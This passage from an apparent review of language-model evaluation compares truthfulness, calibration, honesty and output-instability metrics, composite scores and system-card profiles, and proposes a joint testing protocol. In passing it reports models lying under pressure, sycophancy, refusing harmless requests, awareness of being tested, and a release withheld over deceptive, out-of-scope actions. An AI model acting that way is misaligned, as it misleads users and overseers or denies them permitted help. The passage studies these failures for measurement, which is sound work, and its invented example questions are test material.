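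Kearns used far more data, with scores from 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve predicting each task's score from model size, and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average fell to 0.48, so size accounts for some of the agreement between tasks, but most of it remains.

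The remaining correlation may still partly reflect general ability, because size predicts ability poorly across model generations. Ren and colleagues report capability scores of 1.10 for Llama 3 8B and 1.21 for the older Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters. Better training data and methods can raise scores on every task at once, and controlling for size does not remove that shared improvement.

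Kearns also fitted statistical models that explain the 19 scores through a few hidden abilities. In a standard version, one dominant ability accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In Kearns's preferred version, which includes model size and allows for scores flattening out near 0% and 100%, three substantial abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns takes this as evidence that the dominant ability mostly reflected model size.

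But another version of the analysis, which allowed for the flattening and left size out, found almost the same three abilities, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The change therefore seems to come from how the analysis treats very high and very low scores, not from separating out size. Including size did give a better balance between fit and complexity. The version with size also had a lower average error than an earlier method when predicting scores on an unseen task (1.16 versus 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

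Kearns used no safety benchmarks, so the results don't directly show how truthfulness or honesty relates to size. They do mean that a partial correlation depends on what the tester holds constant. Controlling for size, training compute or a capability score could give three different correlations for the same pair of benchmarks, so testers should report which one they controlled for.

### Which measures share a set of models

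Ren and colleagues and Desai and colleagues each cover only some of the measures that people treat as interchangeable:

| Measure | Ren and colleagues | Desai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA, as knowledge |
| Hallucination | HaluEval | no separate concept |
| Calibration | Brier score and RMSCE | none |
| Honesty | sycophancy only | sycophancy, as unsafe behaviour |
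| Output instability | none | none |

Two measures' correlations with a third don't determine their correlation with each other, so combining results from different studies won't reliably fill the gaps. If honesty and stability each had a correlation of 0.6 with capability, then by the same reasoning as before, the correlation between them could be anything from −0.28 to 1. Even those limits might not hold if the two figures came from different sets of models.

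Testers would need to run all five kinds of measure on the same large set of models. Estimating a true correlation of 0.3 to within about 0.15 either way takes roughly 145 unrelated models. Desai and colleagues used 53 models from only 31 families, and allowed for this by resampling whole families when they calculated confidence intervals. Adding more sizes of the same few models would increase the count without adding much information.

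## Combining the metrics in one evaluation

Someone evaluating a model on all these measures could treat them as measuring one underlying problem, average them into a single score, or report each one separately.

### One concept: miscalibration

Hu and colleagues argue for a single concept, miscalibration, that covers hallucination, homogenised output (much the same response where many would be valid) and wrongful refusal. They use the word broadly, for a mismatch between something a model produces and what it should match, and distinguish four kinds.

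| Kind | What they assess | What it should match | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | sampled outcomes | a distribution specified in the prompt | choosing 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10 |
| Semantic | confidence in a claim | whether the claim is correct | stating confidently that "strawberry" contains two Rs |
| Distributional | the spread of valid outputs | a reference distribution, such as what people write | stories that keep returning to the same clichés |
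| Metacognitive | the model's estimate of its competence or of an action's value | how well it does, or how useful the action is | refusing a harmless request because it contains the word "kill" |

Hallucination is mainly semantic miscalibration, and homogenised output is distributional miscalibration. Hu and colleagues class wrongful refusal as metacognitive miscalibration, because the model overestimates the probability that a request is harmful.

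The table helps testers choose tests because it requires them to specify a target. Suppose a model always answers "Saturn" when asked which planet has the most moons, and always answers "Titan" when asked to name one of Saturn's moons. Both answers are correct and stable. Stability is desirable for the first question, which has only one right answer, but for the second it shows a lack of variety. A tester therefore needs to know how many answers are valid to judge whether low output instability is good.

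It is less clear whether the concept explains these failures. Hu and colleagues call their framework "diagnostic rather than causal", but in reply to the objection that the four problems have different causes, they make the stronger claim that all four share a root, the model's inability to represent its own uncertainty accurately. If that were true, better representation of uncertainty should reduce all four problems, and models that did badly on one should do badly on the others, even among models of equal ability. Their position paper does not test these predictions, and they do not expect a single solution to fix all four problems.

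Some of their own examples are evidence against a common cause. If a prompt tells a model that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the model can state that probability correctly but fail to produce heads at that rate. In another example, a model has low confidence in a medical diagnosis but gives it anyway because its training favours answering, so making its confidence more accurate would not fix the problem.

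The framework's best evidence for a shared cause comes from studies in which tuning on human preferences made models' outputs less varied and their confidence less well calibrated. Such tuning could explain why the problems often occur together, but it might cause each one in a different way. On present evidence, the framework mostly redescribes the failures, though in a way that helps testers decide what to measure.

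### Where lying fits

The framework has most difficulty with lying. On Q3 in the running example, the model believes that Canberra is Australia's capital but writes "Sydney" for a travel company. Semantic calibration compares confidence in a claim with its correctness, so an unhedged "Sydney" counts as the same failure as the unhedged "Mercury" on Q7, even though the model believes its answer to Q7. A lie that happened to be true would not count as miscalibration.

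Hu and colleagues describe sycophancy as too much confidence that the user is right. This description fits a model whose belief has changed, but not one that names Sydney as Australia's capital under pressure and answers "Canberra" again as soon as it is asked a neutral question.

They also distinguish calibration from alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as people want. A model can predict the consequences of an action accurately and still act against people's preferences. Under this distinction, lying is a failure of alignment. To cover lying, the framework would need a fifth comparison, between what a model states and what it believes. If a mismatch between those two also counted as miscalibration, the word would apply to almost any mismatch.

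### One composite number

A composite avoids the question of whether the measures share a cause, but it has to trade one against another. Suppose two models have these scores for truthfulness and honesty:

| | Truthfulness | Honesty | Average | Geometric mean | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| More honest model | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

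Both models have the same average, although one lies much more often. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two scores, slightly favours the more honest model, and taking the lower of the two scores favours it strongly. The choice of formula therefore determines how much truthfulness can make up for lying. With the average, ten extra percentage points of truthfulness make up for ten extra points of lies, and few people would choose that rate if they had to state it openly.

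Scores given equal weight in an average can still have unequal influence on it. Suppose a tester rescales five scores to have the same spread and averages them. Three of the scores correlate at 0.8 with one another because they all follow general ability, while honesty and stability are uncorrelated with each other and with the other three. The average then has a correlation of 0.83 with each of the three ability-related scores, but only 0.32 with honesty. A model's rank on this average would mostly reflect its ability.

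A composite score can be useful even if its parts correlate weakly. If a tester adds up several arithmetic tests to measure skill in arithmetic, a weak correlation suggests that some of them measure something else. But a composite can also summarise different things that matter for the same purpose, which psychologists call a formative measure. The Apgar score, for example, summarises a newborn's condition by giving 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. The total is useful whether or not the five signs correlate, because it isn't meant to measure a single trait behind them.

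A formative composite needs a clear purpose, weights that suit that purpose, and parts for which a good result on one can compensate for a bad result on another. Artificial Analysis' net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, meets these conditions for a user who thinks a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good. An average of truthfulness and honesty isn't based on any such user's priorities. A company that won't accept a model that often lies to its customers needs a minimum honesty score that applies however accurate the model is.

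### A composite for agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, combine a profile with a composite. They define twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What its metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs |
| Robustness | whether success rates hold up when tools fail, data formats change or the instructions are reworded |
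| Predictability | whether the agent's confidence matches its success |
| Safety | how often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

One study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The agents attempted each task five times, attempted five reworded versions of it, and rated their confidence when they finished. Over about two years of releases, accuracy rose substantially but reliability improved only slightly.

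Rabanser and colleagues average an agent's scores for consistency, robustness and predictability to get an overall score. They leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. Under their safety formula, an agent that causes the most serious kind of harm in 1% of its tasks still scores 0.99. They treat safety as a limit that an agent must meet regardless of its other strengths.

The average can hide other differences. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, but on the general-assistant tasks their confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than before, and in some of the newest models it did so less well. A user who relies on confidence to decide which results to check would have gained little from the improved calibration.

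The overall score partly depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. Its predictability part is one minus the Brier score, which tends to improve with accuracy. Consistency of outcome also depends on accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a task with frequency p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. For an agent with overall accuracy A, average consistency can't be lower than (2A − 1)². An agent that is 95% accurate must therefore score at least 0.81 on consistency, while one that is 50% accurate could score anything from 0 to 1. This overlap will matter more as agents improve. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect agent is automatically consistent, but argue that current agents are far from perfect.

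Robustness to rewording compares total success rates, so an agent that succeeds on the same number of tasks after rewording gets full marks, even if it fails on different ones. The discrimination formula, as written, gives no credit when a success and a failure have equal confidence, so the running example would score 10/18, or 0.56, instead of the usual AUROC of 0.75.

### What developers report separately

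AI companies describe their tests of a new model in a system card, and these cards are mostly profiles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one section on hallucinations and another on deceiving users, which includes a test with a broken search tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October, keeps the same division. But individual tests can change between cards. The Astra card, from September, lists a test called "Coding Deception", while the October update and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) list "Blocker Deception". Readers comparing deception across these releases would first have to check whether the two tests measure the same thing.

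Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 shows why separate results are useful. Compared with Sonnet 4.6, the model was much better on hallucination and sycophancy, but slightly more likely to follow harmful system prompts and to give discouraging or moralising answers. A single average could have shown an improvement and hidden both declines.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is also divided in this way. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card's sections on honesty, self-serving bias and awareness of graders, among others. According to cheema, the card scores awareness of being tested but barely estimates the effects of that awareness. This objection points to a weakness of profiles in general, which is that one score may affect how far a reader should trust the others.

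Release reports for language models often omit calibration metrics. GPT-4's report included calibration curves, but Hu and colleagues found no calibration metrics in the later major reports they surveyed, including those for OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, Anthropic's up to Claude 4.6, and Google's Gemini 1.5, 2.5 and 3 Pro. Some of these reports did give factual accuracy. The survey predates GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 4, so it can't show whether newer reports also omit calibration metrics.

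A card can use the word "calibrated" without reporting a calibration metric. Mowshowitz quotes the Mythos 5.2 card as describing the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", meaning that it overestimates how new its scientific ideas are. This is a judgement about the model's work with expert teams, not a comparison of its stated confidence with its accuracy.

Scores under separate headings may not measure separate things either. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on the BBQ benchmark is often the only measure of bias in recent commercial releases. Yet BBQ's model rankings resemble those from reasoning tests more than those from other bias tests. A card could therefore appear to cover both reasoning and bias while mostly measuring reasoning twice.

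Profiles also don't specify how to reach a decision, and one solution is to set minimum standards. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*, reports that OpenAI cancelled an October release because the model didn't meet the company's standards for staying within scope, acting only with authorisation and reporting its actions openly. If these are true minimums, a high score for factual accuracy can't make up for missing them. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that agents meet similar thresholds for consistency and safety before deployment, with stricter requirements for agents that work without human review.

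*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, also recommends a profile, with separate results for capability, behavioural robustness and a company's governance disclosures instead of one safety score. For the measures discussed here, a profile with minimum standards is the best of the three designs, because truthfulness, calibration and honesty can change independently and users weigh them differently.

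### Tests for a new signal

A profile becomes hard to use if it keeps growing, so a new signal should pass some tests before testers add it.

| Test | What the tester checks |
|---|---|
| Repeatability | whether measuring the same model again gives nearly the same result |
| Agreement | whether the signal correlates strongly with other measures of the same concept |
| Separation | whether it still varies between models of equal accuracy and capability |
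| Robustness to format | whether it gives similar results with, for example, multiple-choice and written answers |
| Added prediction | whether it improves predictions of error when combined with signals that testers already have |

A signal should be both repeatable and separate from accuracy, but these requirements are in tension. A signal that matched accuracy perfectly across models would be repeatable but redundant, and random noise would be useless even though it is separate from accuracy.

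### How output instability does on these tests

**Repeatability.** The answers to a question may vary, but the amount of variation should be about the same when a tester measures it again. This depends on the number of resamples. Suppose the chance that a resample matches the model's original answer averages 0.75 across questions, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If a tester draws two batches of k resamples for every question, the expected correlation between the batches is

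0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.125/k).

The 0.0625 is the real variance between questions, and 0.125/k is the variance due to sampling. The correlation is 0.71 with five resamples, 0.83 with ten and 0.91 with twenty. Five resamples are enough for a rough comparison, but they make instability look less closely related to other measures than it is. A true correlation of 0.6 with another signal would appear as about 0.51, even if the tester measured the other signal perfectly.

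Benchmark studies often compare results without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used either.

Resampling and rewording may rank models differently, even though both measure output instability. Among the nine models Matta and colleagues compared, smaller ones were more sensitive to rewording. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones over repeated runs. But these studies used different tasks and settings, and Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit of small models found no dependable link between size and sensitivity to wording. Until someone applies both methods to the same large set of models and questions, testers should report the two results separately.

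Some small models are consistent, which suggests that stability and ability are different properties. But the formula for agents shows that a model that is almost always right must also be stable, so accuracy and stability become harder to separate as accuracy approaches 100%. Neither of the large correlation studies measured instability, so it is unclear how much stability varies among equally capable models.

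Agreement among repeated samples depends heavily on the number of possible answers. If a model guesses at random between "yes" and "no", its more common answer will make up 69% of five samples on average, and never less than 60%. If it guesses among 50 equally likely names, the most common answer will make up only about 24% on average. The model knows nothing in either case, so testers should compare agreement only between questions of the same format, or correct for the level expected from guessing.

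Instability rates also depend on the temperature setting. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could, while Desai and colleagues used 1, so a rate measured under one of these settings would not be comparable with a rate measured under the other.

**Added prediction.** This is the strongest argument for including instability, although the gain in the running example is small.

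| Signal | AUROC for the nine answers |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.75 |
| Agreement among resamples | 0.78 |
| Average of the two | 0.78 |

Adding agreement to stated confidence raises the total from 13.5 to 14 out of 18. The model states 0.6 confidence for Q6, which is correct, and for Q8 and Q9, which are wrong. Agreement is higher for Q6 than for the other two, which turns two ties into wins. But agreement is slightly lower for the correct answer to Q4 than for the confident mistake on Q7, which turns a tie into a loss. Stated confidence adds nothing to agreement, because it doesn't separate any right answer from a wrong one with the same agreement.

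The benefit can be larger for a particular use than AUROC suggests. If a user has time to check only two answers, agreement picks out Q8 and Q9, which are both wrong. Stated confidence is tied for Q6, Q8 and Q9, so checking two of them at random would find 1.33 errors on average.

Testers must measure any gain on new questions. A flexible classifier trained on these nine answers could reach an AUROC of 0.89 by learning that slight disagreement is a better sign of a correct answer than perfect agreement. That rule works here only because the model repeated the same wrong answer to Q7 and varied its correct answers to Q4 and Q6, so it would probably fail on other questions.

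Detecting a small gain also requires a large test set. With 600 correct and 300 wrong answers, an AUROC of about 0.78 has a standard error of roughly 0.015. If the errors in two such AUROCs are correlated at 0.5, their difference has about the same standard error, so a gain of 0.03 is only just distinguishable from chance.

The comparison should also include cheap alternatives. If a model's answers are unstable mainly because a question is about something obscure, a classifier given only the question might predict errors as well as agreement does. Matta and colleagues found that agreement discriminated much better than stated confidence, but scoring each signal separately does not show what each adds to the other. Measuring agreement also requires several extra responses per question, and a tester could spend the same money querying a second model.

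Output instability is therefore useful as a warning that an individual answer may be wrong, at least where stable errors are not too common. The case for ranking models by it is weaker, because it is uncertain whether different methods of measuring it agree and whether it is distinct from capability.

### A minimal joint protocol

Testers could settle several of these issues by recording every quantity for the same models and questions. Rabanser and colleagues already collect outcomes, repeated runs, reworded tasks and stated confidence together, but they don't test whether an agent contradicts its beliefs. A minimal protocol for factual questions would record the following.

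| Record for each question | What it allows testers to calculate |
|---|---|
| The model's answer, graded as correct, partially correct, wrong or an abstention | accuracy, coverage, selective risk and each version of the hallucination rate |
| Its stated confidence in that answer | calibration error, Brier score and AUROC |
| The confidence that a reader would take from its wording | faithful expression of confidence, when compared with the resamples |
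| Five resamples of the question, including refusals | agreement, semantic entropy and internal confidence |
| One answer to each of five rewordings | instability under rewording |
| Five more neutral answers and answers to two related questions | whether the model has a consistent belief, and what it is |
| Three statements under pressure | honesty, and how often the model lies on the same prompt |

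The ten invented questions in the first section use a reduced version of this record. It leaves out rewordings of the questions, judgements of the model's wording and the separate answers used to establish what the model believes.

Each question must have one known answer, allow the model to abstain, and fit a realistic prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false. Testers should choose the questions before they see how the models answer. If they keep only questions that one model gets wrong, that model will look worse than the others. When a question is based on a supplied document, testers should grade the answer against both the document and the facts.

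The tester should collect the original answer, the resamples, the rewordings and the statements under pressure in separate conversations, so that one response does not influence another. The request for confidence can follow the original answer in the same conversation. The tester should measure the reader's confidence from the wording of the original answer alone, because a model may hedge differently after giving a number.

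The tester uses one batch of neutral answers to measure stability and another to establish beliefs. If the same batch were used for both, a single chance variation, like the one on Q4, could lower the model's stability score and raise its honesty score, creating a misleading correlation. Separate batches remove this shared error, though a truly unstable model will still have fewer beliefs to contradict.

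Measuring the effect of rewording a prompt also requires a baseline, because a model that samples its answers at random will sometimes give different answers to the same wording. If two answers to the same prompt disagree 10% of the time and answers to two rewordings disagree 25% of the time, only the extra 15 percentage points are evidence that wording matters.

The tester should also record the model version, the temperature or default setting, the grader, and any sign that the model recognised the test. Asking some questions in both multiple-choice and written form would help separate the effects of format from real differences between models.

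This protocol requires 22 responses per question: one original answer, one statement of confidence, ten resamples, five rewordings, two related questions and three statements under pressure. A test of 1,000 questions on 50 models would need 1.1 million responses, plus grading. This is feasible for short answers but expensive for agents that work for hours. For those, testers could collect the full record on a random subset of tasks, and only the outcome and stated confidence on the rest.

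Testers should publish the results for each question, not just the totals, as Desai and colleagues did with their models' outputs and scores. Readers could then choose their own denominators and resample whole questions to estimate how uncertain each metric and each correlation is. They could also correct mistakes in the answer key. Rabanser and colleagues used a customer-service test whose original version had errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. When they removed these tasks, calibration was among the scores that improved most, because a confident agent with the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. A wrong entry in the key can affect accuracy, calibration and discrimination together, and readers can recalculate all three if they have the results for each question.
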